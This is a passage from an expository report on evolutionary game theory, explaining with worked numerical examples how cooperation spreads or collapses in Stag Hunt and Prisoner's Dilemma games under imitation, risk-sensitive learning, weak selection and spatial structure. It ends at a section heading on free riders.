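Players who can leave a bad partner also avoid getting stuck in defection. In a model by Jeffrey Ely that Weidenholzer describes, players choose both a strategy and one of two islands, and they meet only people on their own island. If everyone lives on one island and defects, a single player who moves to the empty island and cooperates by mistake attracts all the others. Defection can no longer spread by contact, because neighbours move away instead of defecting too.

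Ahmed Anwar's version limits how many players fit on each island. With 100 players and the payoffs from the running example, defection prevails on both islands in the long run if each holds at most 66. If each holds between 67 and 99, cooperators fill one island and defectors keep the other.

Skyrms and Robin Pemantle let players in a small group learn whom to visit. Each player became more likely to return to partners with whom it had earned high payoffs. Stag hunters learned to meet other stag hunters, and hare hunters ended up with one another. When players sometimes copied the most successful member of the group, and changed partners much faster than strategies, stag hunting gradually spread to everyone. When players instead changed strategy by choosing the best reply, the group split into stag hunters and hare hunters, and the two types never met.

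### Players who like risk

These results assume that players compare average payoffs. Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, replaced the average by the entropic risk measure, which values an uncertain payoff at

(1/β) × ln(average of e^(β × payoff)).

A positive β gives extra weight to high payoffs and describes a risk-seeking player, while a negative β describes a risk-averse one. At β = 0 the value is the ordinary average. Against an opponent equally likely to cooperate or defect in the running Stag Hunt example, the average payoff is 1.75 for cooperation and 2 for defection. For a player with β = 1, the value of cooperation is 2.84 and that of defection is 2.43.

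The tipping point becomes

x* = (e^(βP) − e^(βS)) / (e^(βR) − e^(βT) + e^(βP) − e^(βS)),

which gives these values in the running game:

| β | Tipping point |
|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.89 |
| 0 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0.12 |

When players make rare errors, a large well-mixed population therefore ends up cooperating once β exceeds about 0.25. The same threshold applies on a ring if each player meets one of her two neighbours at random. If she plays both in every round, she knows the exact payoff of each strategy against their current choices, so her attitude to risk makes no difference.

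In *Heterogeneous Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning in Coordination Games*, Mohammadi, Fong and Zhang (2026) study a well-mixed population in which only some players seek risk. Their example has R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 0, which gives a tipping point of two thirds, as in the running game. Out of 100 players, at least 34 must be risk-seeking (β = 2) for cooperation to win in the long run. If those 34 cooperate, 33 errors by other players are enough to move the population past the tipping point, whereas it takes 34 errors to undo universal cooperation.

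With 30 such players, the population settles into a lasting split in which those 30 cooperate and the other 70 defect. The average payoff is then 1.97, slightly less than the 2 that everyone would earn if all defected and less than half of what they would earn if all cooperated. Making the 30 even fonder of risk doesn't help, because the number of errors needed to convert the other 70 stays the same. The model gives no estimate of how long the long run takes, and a jump that needs 33 errors at once is subject to the same delay that Ellison found in large populations without neighbours.

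## Neighbours who can see further than they play

A defector beside a cluster who copies his best-paid neighbour can compare himself only with the cooperators he plays. These are the worst-paid cooperators along that edge, because their partners include him and other defectors. The cooperators one step further in earn more, but he can't see their payoffs. In some models he can, because players play only their nearest neighbours but can copy anyone within a larger distance. The playing range is the distance within which a player has partners, and the viewing range is the distance within which the player can see payoffs and copy strategies.

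### A ring with a view of two steps

On a ring, the last cooperator before the defectors earns R + S, the defector opposite her earns T + P, and the cooperator behind her earns 2R. In the running Stag Hunt these payoffs are 3.5, 4 and 7. If everyone copies the best-paid player within one step, nothing moves, because the defector sees only 3.5 and the last cooperator sees 7. With a view of two steps, the defector sees the 7 as well and starts cooperating. The front advances when

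2R > T + P.

Every Stag Hunt meets this condition because R is larger than both T and P. In the running Prisoner's Dilemma example, both sides of the condition equal 4, so nobody moves.

In a Stag Hunt, 2R is also the most anyone on the ring can earn, and only a cooperator between two cooperators earns it. Everyone within two steps of such a player copies her. Three adjacent cooperators therefore become five, then seven, and eventually fill the ring, whatever the other players do.

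The wider view also matters when copying involves chance. In *On the Imitation Strategy for Games on Graphs*, Cooper, Dyer and Mohanaraj (2011) studied proportional imitation on a large ring where players see only the two neighbours they play. They proved that a random starting population almost certainly ends in universal cooperation if R + S is greater than T + P, and in universal defection if R + S is less than T + P. In the running Stag Hunt, R + S is 3.5 and T + P is 4, so the population almost certainly ends in defection.

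Suppose instead that each player looks at one random player within two steps. In the Stag Hunt, the defector at the front has a one-in-four chance of looking at the cooperator who earned 7, and then copies her with probability 3/7, so he switches with probability 3/28. The cooperator facing him switches with probability 1/56, which is one-sixth as likely. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the defector at the front sees nobody who earned more than he did, while the cooperator switches with probability 1/12.

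### The second row of a cluster on the grid

On the eight-neighbour grid, a view of two steps takes in 24 players. A defector on a straight front can now see the second row of cooperators, who have eight cooperating neighbours each. The front advances when

8R > 3T + 5P.

When players could see one step away, this comparison decided only whether the front retreated, and the front could not advance unless 5R + 3S exceeded 3T + 5P. S no longer matters, because the cooperators whom the defectors copy never play against a defector. The front advances at least one row per round, however much a lone cooperator loses.

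| Game (R, T, P, S) | Front cooperator | Cooperator behind her | Front defector | View of one step | View of two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skyrms's Stag Hunt (4, 3, 3, 0) | 20 | 32 | 24 | stands still | advances one row |
| running Stag Hunt (3.5, 3, 1, 0) | 17.5 | 28 | 14 | advances one row | advances two rows |
| running Prisoner's Dilemma (2, 3, 1, 0) | 10 | 16 | 14 | stands still | advances one row |

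In the running Stag Hunt example, cooperators gain two rows per round because defectors in the second row can see the front cooperators, who earn more than any defector nearby.

In Skyrms's game, a three-by-three block of stag hunters never changes size when players see only one step away. When they see two steps, the hunter at the block's centre earns 32 and every hare hunter earns 24, so the block grows to 25 hunters, then 49, then 81. As on the ring, a single block of nine is enough to convert the whole grid in every Stag Hunt, because nobody can earn more than the hunter at its centre.

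In Skyrms's game, one stag hunter with seven stag-hunting neighbours is enough, since she earns 28. If 30 per cent of the players on a grid of 10,000 are randomly chosen to start as stag hunters, about four of them will have that many stag-hunting neighbours. If 10 per cent are, almost certainly none will. In a well-mixed population, stag hunting spreads only if more than 75 per cent of players already hunt stag.

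In *Stag Hunt with Neighbors*, a chapter of his 2004 book, Skyrms presents Ellison's ring as unfavourable to cooperation, then turns to a square grid for a more favourable result. He keeps the assumptions he used for bargaining between neighbours, on which he and the philosopher Jason Alexander published in 1999. In the bargaining model, the convention of splitting equally could spread from a few players to the whole population.

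The blog Crawl Across the Ocean (2010) quotes the book's conclusion about the Stag Hunt. A few stag hunters come to deal mostly with one another, by chance or by seeking each other out, and then prosper and spread. Skyrms adds that this is easier if "imitation neighborhoods are larger than interaction neighborhoods". With his own payoffs, "easier" is an understatement, because a straight front of stag hunters doesn't move at all unless players imitate over a larger neighborhood than they play in.

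### A lone defector with a larger audience

The Prisoner's Dilemma also meets the front condition, with 16 against 14, so the condition does not distinguish the running games. A three-by-three block of cooperators in this Prisoner's Dilemma grows to 25, then 49, then 81, exactly as in Skyrms's Stag Hunt.

A cooperative cluster can still be invaded from inside. A lone defector among cooperators earns 24, and now 24 players can see him instead of eight. They all copy him, forming a square of 25 defectors that grows to 81 in the next round. After that, cooperators regain ground along the middle of each side, but the defectors at the corners earn 18, more than any cooperator, and keep spreading outwards. The wider view therefore speeds up the spread of defection as well as cooperation.

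In milder Prisoner's Dilemmas, cooperation can recover from a lone defector. If R is between 2.57 and 3, with the other payoffs unchanged, the number of defectors goes from 1 to 25, then to 5, and then to zero. If R is between 2.25 and 2.57, the number cycles through 1, 25 and 9. In the Stag Hunt, nobody copies the lone defector because cooperators two steps away from him earn more than his 24, and he copies them after one round.

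### Information on other networks

Alós-Ferrer and Weidenholzer (2008), in *Contagion and efficiency*, extended the argument to networks of any shape. Each player plays the game with immediate neighbours, sees some players beyond them, and copies successful actions. If interactions are not too global and information travels far enough, the payoff-dominant action is the only one that can spread from a small group to everyone, even if the other action is risk-dominant. Morris had shown that when players best reply instead, a payoff-dominant action can't spread this way unless it is also risk-dominant or tied for risk dominance.

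On the grid, the two conditions require that at least one member of the group has only other members as partners, and that someone outside the group can see that member. If every member has a partner outside the group, nobody in it will earn the full reward.

At the opposite extreme, players see only their partners. Suppose they meet in random pairs and copy the partner if the partner earned more. In a mixed pair the hare hunter always earns more, and in any other pair both earn the same. Stag hunters can therefore become hare hunters but never the reverse, even if a shared stag is worth a hundred hares.

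Looking at one random member of the population instead of the partner helps, because a hare hunter may then see a stag hunter whose hunt succeeded. But if players make rare errors, the population still hunts hare in the long run, however large R is. After one error in a population of stag hunters, chance can convert the rest to hare. Converting a population of hare hunters to stag takes two errors, because a lone stag hunter has nobody to hunt with. If everyone instead copies the member with the highest payoff in the whole population, a single successful pair of stag hunters converts everybody.

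A similar pattern appears in minimum-effort games, where each player's payoff depends on the lowest effort among those she plays with. In *Imitation and the role of information in overcoming coordination failures*, Alós-Ferrer and Weidenholzer (2014) considered several imitation rules, including copying the best neighbour and proportional imitation. Inefficient conventions arose on every network when players could see only those they played with, but efficient conventions arose on networks that met an additional condition when players could see further.

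### Playing further than one can see

Players' viewing range can also be smaller than their playing range. In *The Dynamics of Norms and Conventions Under Local Interactions and Imitation*, Ille uses an example from the economist Samuel Bowles about farmers in the Indian village of Palanpur. They sow too late for the best harvest, because birds would eat the seed of anyone who sowed early alone. The farmers copy what they see in nearby fields, but the birds feed over a much larger area. An early sower's success therefore depends on many farmers whose fields she doesn't watch.

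Ille simulated a Stag Hunt with R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 0, which has the same tipping point as the running game, on grids of 10,000 and 441 players. Players copied whichever player in view had the highest payoff. He varied how far players could play and how far they could see, each from one step to five. When both ranges grew together, the population became more likely to settle on hare hunting. With more partners, each player's first payoff is closer to the population average, and at an even split hare hunters average 2.5 per partner against 2 for stag hunters. Fewer stag hunters therefore survive the first round. The smallest group of stag hunters that can last also grows, from 6 players when both ranges are one step to 14, 30 and 48 at two, three and four steps. Stag hunting did better on large grids than on small ones because large grids are more likely to contain such a group by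 chance.

Hare hunting won even more often when players played over a longer range than they could see. A straight front between stag and hare hunters shows why. If everyone plays all 24 players within two steps, a stag hunter on the front has 14 stag-hunting partners and earns 56, while the hare hunter opposite earns 58. If the hare hunter can see only one step, he sees no stag hunter who earned more than he did, and the front doesn't move. If he can see two steps, he sees a stag hunter in the second row who earned 76, and switches to hunting stag.

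Alós-Ferrer and Weidenholzer showed in 2006 that, on a ring, the payoff-dominant action wins if the population is large enough relative to the neighbourhood. *Imitation network size and efficiency* tested this condition with more than 100,000 simulations. The payoff-dominant action also won in many cases that violated the condition, and its success declined gradually as cases moved further from meeting it.

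### Copying the strategy that pays more on average

A defector who compares average payoffs can also learn something about the inside of a region without seeing further than he plays. In *Altruists, Egoists and Hooligans in a Local Interaction Model* (Eshel, Samuelson and Shaked, 1996), players on a ring see only themselves and their two neighbours, and each adopts the strategy that earned more on average among these three. An altruist adds 1 to each neighbour's payoff and subtracts C from his own, while an egoist does neither. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and the running example corresponds to C = 1.

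The egoist at the front earns 1 and the egoist behind him earns 0, so he sees egoists earning 1/2 on average and the altruist beside him earning 1 − C. He becomes an altruist if C is below 1/2. A lone egoist among altruists earns 2, so both his neighbours become egoists, but they then see egoists earning 1/2 on average and switch back. Egoists therefore survive only in small pockets, and at least 60 per cent of the players end up altruists unless everyone ends up an egoist. If strategies are random at the start, the chance that altruism survives approaches one as the ring gets longer. If C is above 1/2, as in the running Prisoner's Dilemma example, altruists can't advance.

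With T = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, this rule moves the cooperators' front forward only when R exceeds 3, which is exactly when the game is a Stag Hunt. In the running Stag Hunt example, the defector at the front compares 3.5 for cooperation with an average of 3 for defection, and switches to cooperation. In the running Prisoner's Dilemma example, the cooperator at the front compares an average of 3 for cooperation with 4 for defection, and switches to defection.

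Eshel and colleagues' formulas also show that stag hunting can expand against a risk-dominant alternative only if T exceeds P. T and P are equal in Skyrms's game, so stag hunting can't expand there when players compare average payoffs over one step, though it can when they see two steps.

### Copying a payoff without copying the place

A copier treats a high payoff as the result of the strategy, although much of it comes from the player's position, so he may earn less than the player he copied. In the running Prisoner's Dilemma example, a front defector who earned 14 sees a cooperator with 16 and starts cooperating. He is now a front cooperator with five cooperating neighbours, and he earns 10. One round later the front has moved past him and he earns 16, but he would earn 24 by defecting.

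In Skyrms's Stag Hunt, a hare hunter who earned 24 switches to stag, earns 20 for one round, and then earns 32. Going back to hare would then give him only 24. The objection is right that switching is a mistake in the first round of both games. But hunting stag becomes the best reply once enough neighbours do it too, whereas cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma is never the best reply, however many neighbours cooperate.

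One player who understands the game and chooses best replies among copiers would therefore affect the two games very differently. In the running Stag Hunt example, she keeps defecting as the front of cooperators reaches her, but cooperates once all eight neighbours do, because cooperating then earns her 28 and defecting 24. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, she keeps defecting and earns 24, and everyone within two steps copies her.

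People may not analyse games this way. Eshel and colleagues argue that real players may not know that they are in a game, who their opponents are or what payoff each choice would bring, but they can usually tell how well others are doing. Ille adds that people who want to become actors look at the richest and most famous actors, not the average one. His example supports the rule as a description of behaviour, but it also illustrates the objection, since few who copy a star will earn a star's income. *Individual and Cultural Learning in Stag Hunt* suggests that learning from others may be the better rule in games where players must coordinate on cooperation, though not in all games.

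### Errors

In a Stag Hunt where players see two steps away, errors make cooperation safer, whereas under best reply they undermined it. On a ring of hare hunters, three adjacent errors can start a takeover by stag hunters. Hare hunting can't take over while any stag hunter has stag hunters on both sides, and a stag hunter loses that position only if she or a neighbour errs. Each error can remove at most three players from that position, so undoing universal cooperation on a ring of 100 takes at least 34 errors. Under best reply in the running game, two adjacent errors are enough to undo it, however long the ring is.

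By the same argument, nine errors are enough to start stag hunting on the eight-neighbour grid, and ending it takes at least one error for every nine players, or 1,112 on a grid of 10,000 players. If errors are rare enough, the population therefore spends almost all its time cooperating, even in Stag Hunts where defection is strongly risk-dominant.

The wait can be very long. If each player errs once in 100 rounds, three adjacent errors occur on a ring of 100 players about once in 10,000 rounds. In the running Stag Hunt on the grid, six errors in a two-by-three rectangle are enough, but they occur about once in 50 million rounds on a grid of 10,000. A grid that starts with no cluster of cooperators will probably stay that way in practice. In the simulations in Ille's *Simulating Conventions and Norms under Local Interactions and Imitation* (2013), errors at a low rate made no difference to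 the results either, and letting players revise less often changed only the time the population took to settle.

In the running Prisoner's Dilemma with a view of two steps, a single error is enough for defection to spread through a cooperating grid. Eshel and colleagues found that their altruists fare better than these cooperators when C is below 1/2. Three adjacent altruists can take over a ring of egoists, while the number of errors needed to eliminate all altruists grows with the length of the ring. An error among altruists produces a pocket of at most three egoists, and pockets that merge shrink again.

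That result weakened when players interacted with, and looked at, two neighbours on each side. Altruists still survived rare errors when C was between 5/6 and 1, but not when it was between 3/4 and 5/6. When C is lower, altruists can survive in groups of three instead of five, so errors can pack pockets of egoists more densely between them, until one more error in the right place eliminates altruism. Each step needs only one error, while bringing altruism back needs four at once. But the errors have to happen in a very particular order, which becomes less likely as the ring grows. Eshel and colleagues therefore left open whether altruists or egoists would prevail on a long ring with occasional errors.

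## Populations in which payoffs have only a small effect

In the simulations that started from random populations, a higher payoff strongly affected whom players copied. Outside a model, one game may be only a small part of what decides whether a strategy spreads. In *The Replicator Equation on Graphs*, Ohtsuki and Nowak (2006) therefore give each player a fitness of

1 − w + w × payoff,

where w is the weight of the game, between 0 and 1. Players with higher fitness are more likely to pass on their strategies. Selection is weak when w is close to zero.

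On a straight front in the running Stag Hunt, a cooperator earns 17.5 and the defector opposite earns 14. A player who copies one of the two with probability proportional to fitness picks the cooperator 56 per cent of the time at w = 1, but only 51 per cent at w = 0.01. Payoffs with so little effect can't shape clusters directly, but they can slowly change the proportions of the two strategies.

### Clusters that form by chance

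Neighbours copy each other, so clusters form even if payoffs have no effect. Ohtsuki and Nowak consider a large random network where everyone has k neighbours and a share x of the players cooperate. They calculate that a cooperator's neighbour cooperates with probability ((k − 2)x + 1)/(k − 1), and a defector's neighbour with probability (k − 2)x/(k − 1). With eight neighbours each and half the players cooperating, a cooperator has 4.6 cooperating neighbours on average and a defector has 3.4.

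This arrangement settles quickly, while weak payoffs change x slowly, so the calculation can treat the arrangement as settled at every value of x. It also uses the pair approximation, which assumes that players two links away do not directly influence a player's strategy. This approximation works well in large random networks, which have few short loops. The method works only when k is above 2.

Ohtsuki and Nowak compare several rules for changing strategy:

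- Under pairwise comparison, a player looks at one random neighbour and follows the Fermi rule, with w as the strength of selection.
- Under death–birth updating, a random player dies and her neighbours compete to fill her place, with chances proportional to their fitness.
- Under imitation, a random player either keeps her strategy or copies a neighbour, again with chances proportional to fitness.

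A fourth rule, birth–death updating, picks a player in proportion to fitness, and her offspring replaces a random neighbour. It gives the same results as pairwise comparison.

### The corrected payoffs

For each rule, the share of cooperators follows the ordinary replicator equation, but with corrected payoffs. R and P stay the same. A correction is added to S and subtracted from T:

- pairwise comparison: (R + S − T − P) / (k − 2)
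- death–birth: [(k + 1)(R − P) + S − T] / [(k + 1)(k − 2)]
- imitation: [(k + 3)(R − P) + 3(S − T)] / [(k + 3)(k − 2)]

A positive correction helps cooperators, because they lose less to defectors and defectors gain less from them. As k grows, the corrections shrink towards zero and the network behaves like a well-mixed population. With eight neighbours, the running games become:

| Rule | Stag Hunt: S and T | Stag Hunt: tipping point | Prisoner's Dilemma: S and T |
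|---|---|---|---|
| well-mixed population | 0 and 3 | 0.67 | 0 and 3 |
| pairwise comparison | −0.08 and 3.08 | 0.72 | −0.33 and 3.33 |
| imitation | 0.28 and 2.72 | 0.48 | 0.03 and 2.97 |
| death–birth | 0.36 and 2.64 | 0.43 | 0.11 and 2.89 |

A Stag Hunt population that starts half cooperative therefore ends in cooperation under death–birth updating and imitation, but in defection under pairwise comparison. The Prisoner's Dilemma remains a Prisoner's Dilemma under all three rules because the corrected T is still above 2 and the corrected S is still below 1.

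The rules differ because they compare different players. Pairwise comparison matches a cooperator with a neighbouring defector. On average, both have 1 + (k − 2)x cooperating neighbours, so neither has a better position. In the running Stag Hunt, cooperating earns a higher payoff than defecting once two thirds of a player's eight neighbours, or 5.33, cooperate. Setting 1 + 6x equal to 5.33 gives a tipping point of x = 0.72.

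Under death–birth updating, the competitors are neighbours of the player who died, and in a large random network they are hardly ever neighbours of each other. A competing cooperator has on average one more cooperating neighbour than a competing defector. At an even split, the cooperator has 4.5 cooperating neighbours and earns 15.75, while the defector has 3.5 and earns 15. Under imitation, the revising player also competes with her neighbours, which gives a result between those of the other two rules.

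### Prisoner's Dilemmas that the correction changes

The Prisoner's Dilemma in the running example has a benefit-to-cost ratio of two. For games of this kind, Ohtsuki and Nowak find that cooperators win under death–birth updating if the ratio is above k, the number of neighbours, and under imitation if it is above k + 2. With eight neighbours, the benefit would have to be more than eight times the cost under death–birth updating and more than ten times under imitation. Under pairwise comparison, defectors always win.

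With three neighbours and death–birth updating, other Prisoner's Dilemmas can become different games. The payoffs R = 15, S = 0, T = 16 and P = 8 produce a tipping point at 5/7 cooperators, as in a Stag Hunt. With R = 5, S = 0, T = 8 and P = 1, the population instead settles at half cooperators.

If R rises in the running pair while T, P and S stay at 3, 1 and 0, the corrected game with eight neighbours and death–birth updating becomes a Stag Hunt at R = 2.76, while the uncorrected game becomes one at R = 3. The corrected game's tipping point falls to one half at R = 3.33, compared with R = 4 in a well-mixed population.

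### A scale from risk dominance to payoff dominance

Tarnita, Ohtsuki and colleagues (2009), in *Strategy selection in structured populations*, found a simpler condition that covers many kinds of population. Their players sometimes adopt a random strategy, so neither strategy disappears for good. Cooperation is favoured if, averaged over a very long time, more than half the population cooperates. Under weak selection this happens when

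σR + S > T + σP.

The number σ depends on who meets whom, the rule for changing strategy, the population size and the mutation rate, but not on the payoffs. The proof assumes that small changes in payoffs have smooth effects and that the rule treats the two strategies alike except for their payoffs. A third assumption only fixes the direction of the inequality.

At σ = 1 the condition is R + S > T + P, which is risk dominance. As σ grows, players more often meet others who use their own strategy, so R and P count for more and the payoff-dominant equilibrium is favoured. If σ is infinite, the condition is just R > P, which is payoff dominance.

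For death–birth updating in a large population with k neighbours each, σ = (k + 1)/(k − 1). When the two strategies are equally common, this is the ratio of a competitor's neighbours who share her strategy to those who don't. With eight neighbours it is 4.5/3.5, or 9/7. The two sides of the condition are then 4.5 and 4.29 in the running Stag Hunt example, so cooperation is favoured. In the Prisoner's Dilemma example they are 2.57 and 4.29, so defection is favoured. Both results agree with the corrected payoffs.

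The condition can be rearranged as σ > (T − S)/(R − P). σ must be above 1.2 in the Stag Hunt example and above 3 in the Prisoner's Dilemma example.

| Population and rule | σ | Favoured in the running Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|
| large, well-mixed | 1 | defection |
| eight neighbours, pairwise comparison | 1 | defection |
| eight neighbours, imitation | 1.22 | cooperation |
| eight neighbours, death–birth | 1.29 | cooperation |
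| four neighbours, death–birth | 1.67 | cooperation |
| large ring, death–birth | 3 | cooperation |
| star with one central player, death–birth | 1 | defection |

None of these populations favours cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, although a very large ring comes close to a tie. Cooperation in Skyrms's Stag Hunt, with payoffs of 4, 3, 3 and 0, also requires σ above 3, so by this measure it is as hard for cooperators as this report's Prisoner's Dilemma. Unlike the Prisoner's Dilemma, though, Skyrms's game has a tipping point, which the correction lowers from 0.75 to 0.72 with eight neighbours and death–birth updating. A population with enough stag hunters will therefore keep them.

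Cooperation is harder in small populations because players who compete for the same places make up a larger share of the population. For death–birth updating with N players, Tarnita and colleagues give σ = [(k + 1)N − 4k] / [(k − 1)N]. With eight neighbours, σ exceeds 1.2 only if N is at least 54.

These formulas apply when everyone has the same number of neighbours, k. For networks where the number varies, *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* reports only simulations, which suggest that the average number of neighbours can replace k in some cases.

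### Fronts in continuous space

The corrected replicator equation describes the share of cooperators in the whole population, but not where they are. A different approach treats space as continuous and lets the share x vary from place to place. Players play those around them and also move about at random. Along a line, with position z, the equation is

∂x/∂t = D ∂²x/∂z² + a x(1 − x)(x − x*).

The last term is the replicator equation for a Stag Hunt, with a = R − T + P − S and tipping point x*. The term with D describes diffusion, which smooths out differences between places. Without diffusion, each place would settle on whichever strategy its own starting share favoured.

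Suppose cooperators fill the left half of the line and defectors the right half. Diffusion creates a zone between them where the share falls gradually from 1 to 0. Diffusion alone favours neither side, so the direction of the front depends on the sum of the replicator term's effects across that zone. Adding up x(1 − x)(x − x*) over all shares from 0 to 1 gives (1 − 2x*)/12. This is positive when x* is below one half, so the front moves towards the defectors exactly when cooperation is risk-dominant. Its speed is

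√(aD/2) × (1 − 2x*).

In the running Stag Hunt example, a is 1.5 and x* is 2/3, so the speed is −0.29√D. The region of cooperators shrinks even if it covers almost the whole line at the start, although cooperation is the payoff-dominant equilibrium.

Hofbauer (1997), in *Equilibrium Selection via Travelling Waves*, used such fronts to justify choosing the risk-dominant equilibrium in two-player, two-strategy games. Hofbauer (1999), in *The spatially dominant equilibrium of a game*, generalized the idea by defining an equilibrium as spatially dominant if it takes over all of space once it prevails in a large enough finite region.

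The region has to be large because its edge is curved. There is more space just outside a round patch than just inside it, so diffusion brings more outsiders to the edge than it would on a straight front. In a plane, this slows the edge of a large patch of radius r by about D/r. If a straight front advances at speed c, the patch grows only if its radius exceeds about D/c. At R = 4.5, cooperation is risk-dominant, c is 0.22√D, and a patch of cooperators needs a radius of about 4.5√D to grow. At R = 3.5, every patch of cooperators shrinks, while a patch of defectors grows if its radius is above about 3.5√D.

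Payoffs alone may not decide the winner if players of one strategy move more than players of the other. Hutson and Vickers (1992), in *Travelling waves and dominance of ESS's*, studied fronts between two strategies that each resist invasion, and let the two types diffuse at different rates. They found that the winner depends on both payoffs and diffusion rates, and concluded that "good strategies have large pay-offs and small diffusion rates". Cooperators can therefore make up for some disadvantage in payoffs by moving less than defectors. They also had strong numerical evidence, but no proof, that a front's direction predicts the growth of a local patch, and thought a proof would probably be very difficult.

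A front can also take a very long time to have much effect. *Deterministic Equations for Stochastic Spatial Evolutionary Games* (2010) compares copying with noisy best reply in continuous space. In one coordination game, noisy best reply brought the whole population exponentially fast to the equilibrium that theory predicts. When players copied one another and reacted strongly to payoff differences, the transition was extremely slow, and spatial patterns often formed during it.

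### What Durrett proved for lattices

When payoffs matter little, players mostly copy neighbours at random, which spreads strategies across a lattice much as movement would, even though the players never move. In *Spatial evolutionary games with small selection coefficients*, Durrett (2014) proved theorems that make this precise for infinite lattices in three or more dimensions. If w is small, and space and time are rescaled to match, the shares of the strategies follow a diffusion equation with a replicator term that uses corrected payoffs, as in Ohtsuki and Nowak's result.

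In a game with a tipping point, the strategy that is risk-dominant in the corrected game wins, meaning that any finite region, however large, eventually contains only that strategy. This condition doesn't include the starting share, which decides the outcome in a well-mixed population. Durrett also proved the σ condition for these lattices, with σ = 1 for birth–death updating and (k + 1)/(k − 1) for death–birth updating. If a player is more likely to deal with some neighbours than others, k is an effective number of neighbours.

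On a cubic lattice, where everyone has six neighbours, the winner of the running Stag Hunt depends on the update rule. Durrett's formulas, with simulated values for two of their probabilities, give a corrected tipping point of about 0.24 under death–birth updating, where cooperation wins, and 0.83 under birth–death updating, where defection wins. In the running Prisoner's Dilemma, defection wins under both rules.

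The theorems do not cover the two-dimensional grids used in most simulations. In one or two dimensions, players who copy at random form larger and larger regions that share a single strategy, so there is no lasting local mixture of strategies from which to calculate the corrected payoffs.

Even in three dimensions, a single cluster has to be large to grow. Random copying spreads strategies at a rate that doesn't depend on w, but fronts move more slowly when payoffs have a weaker effect, so the critical radius grows in proportion to 1/√w. On the cubic lattice with death–birth updating and w = 0.01, a ball of cooperators in the running Stag Hunt example needs a radius of a few tens of steps. A ball with a radius of 30 steps contains over 100,000 players, so a finite lattice that starts at random may not contain one.

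### Inherited tendencies to cooperate

In Van Cleve and Lehmann (2013), *Stochastic stability and the evolution of coordination in spatially structured populations*, each animal inherits a probability of cooperating. Selection is weak because a mutant's probability differs only slightly from everyone else's, even though the payoffs can be large. Animals that disperse only a short way tend to interact with relatives, who are likely to share a mutation, but they also compete with those relatives for places to live.

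The scaled relatedness κ combines the two effects and ranges from −1 to 1. It is positive when the benefit of interacting with relatives outweighs the competition with them. The ratio (1 + κ)/(1 − κ) replaces σ in the condition for risk dominance. On a large lattice where each animal has k neighbours, κ is 1/k if payoffs affect the number of offspring, one animal dies at a time and all offspring disperse. With eight neighbours the ratio is 9/7, the same as in Tarnita and colleagues' formula.

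Van Cleve and Lehmann then ask which state a very large population occupies nearly all the time when mutations keep moving it between cooperation and defection. Higher relatedness makes the payoff-dominant strategy more likely to win, even if it isn't risk-dominant. Negative relatedness has the opposite effect. The life cycle also matters. If payoffs affect survival instead of fertility on the same lattice, κ falls to just below zero and the advantage of having neighbours disappears.

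Risk dominance predicts the outcome only approximately in their model. With R = 2, S = 0.15, T = 1.1, P = 1 and no relatedness, cooperation is both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant, yet the population mostly defects. Selection against cooperators when they are rare is stronger there than selection for them when they are common.

The same effect hurts cooperation in the running Stag Hunt. If payoffs had only a small effect on fertility, cooperation would win when κ exceeded 1/11, or about 0.09. When fertility is a baseline of 1 plus the full payoff, κ has to exceed about 0.13. Defection therefore narrowly wins with eight neighbours, where κ is 0.125, but cooperation would win with seven.

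Van Cleve and Lehmann also modelled groups instead of pairs, with a stag hunter's payoff falling by a constant factor for each companion who doesn't join the hunt. Positive relatedness still favoured the payoff-dominant strategy, even in very large groups. Strongly negative relatedness could change the game so much that the population settled on an intermediate probability of cooperating.

### Why simulations with strong selection give different answers

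Some copying rules have no weak-selection version. Durrett points out that shrinking the payoff differences changes nothing when players copy their best neighbour, and the same is true of proportional imitation. Selection can be weakened under the Fermi rule, and when Roca and colleagues did so, the grid's effect faded. This fits the theory, in which pairwise comparison has σ = 1.

On their map of games, where R = 1 and P = 0, the σ condition becomes T − S < σ, so the theory predicts where the border between cooperation and defection should lie for a population that starts half cooperative:

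| Rule with eight neighbours | Border at T − S = | Stag Hunts won by cooperation | Prisoner's Dilemmas won by cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| weak selection, pairwise comparison | 1 | 50% | none |
| weak selection, imitation | 1.22 | 70% | 2% |
| weak selection, death–birth | 1.29 | 74% | 4% |
| copying the best neighbour, straight front on a grid | 1.67 | 94% | 22% |

The Moran rule in their simulations is the same procedure as imitation, but with larger payoff effects, and its small gain in the Stag Hunt is about what the theory predicts. Durrett finds that the theory also resembles Hauert's simulations of a death–birth rule on the four-neighbour grid, where selection was also strong. In Hauert's Stag Hunts, the outcome changes from full cooperation to full defection within a narrow band of payoffs, as the theorems predict for weak selection in higher dimensions.

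The clearest disagreement concerns proportional imitation. As in pairwise comparison, a player looks at one random neighbour, but proportional imitation gave a large gain in the Stag Hunt on the eight-neighbour grid. Clusters explain the difference. Under strong selection, cooperators survive in compact groups, and cooperators at the edges have more cooperating neighbours than the defectors opposite them. Under weak selection, random copying breaks up these edges before cooperators can benefit from them, and in a random network an adjacent cooperator and defector have equally good positions on average.

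In the simulations with proportional imitation, grids with more neighbours helped stag hunters more. Under weak selection with death–birth updating, however, σ falls towards 1 as the number of neighbours rises, whether or not those neighbours are also neighbours of each other. Selection then favours cooperation in the running Stag Hunt example only if players have at most ten neighbours.

Seeing further than one plays, which let stag hunters take over a grid when players copied the best-paid player in view, works against them under weak selection. Tarnita and colleagues give a formula for players who play h others and can learn from g others, with l of them in both groups. For death–birth updating in a large population,

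σ = (gh + l)/(gh − l).

If players play eight neighbours and learn only from those eight, σ is 1.29. If they instead learn from 24 players, including those eight, σ falls to 1.09, which is too low for cooperation in the Stag Hunt in our running example. Players who copy almost at random gain little from seeing a successful stag hunter deep inside a cluster. Learning from more players also weakens the link between the strategies they adopt and those of the people they play.

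## Stag hunting with free riders added

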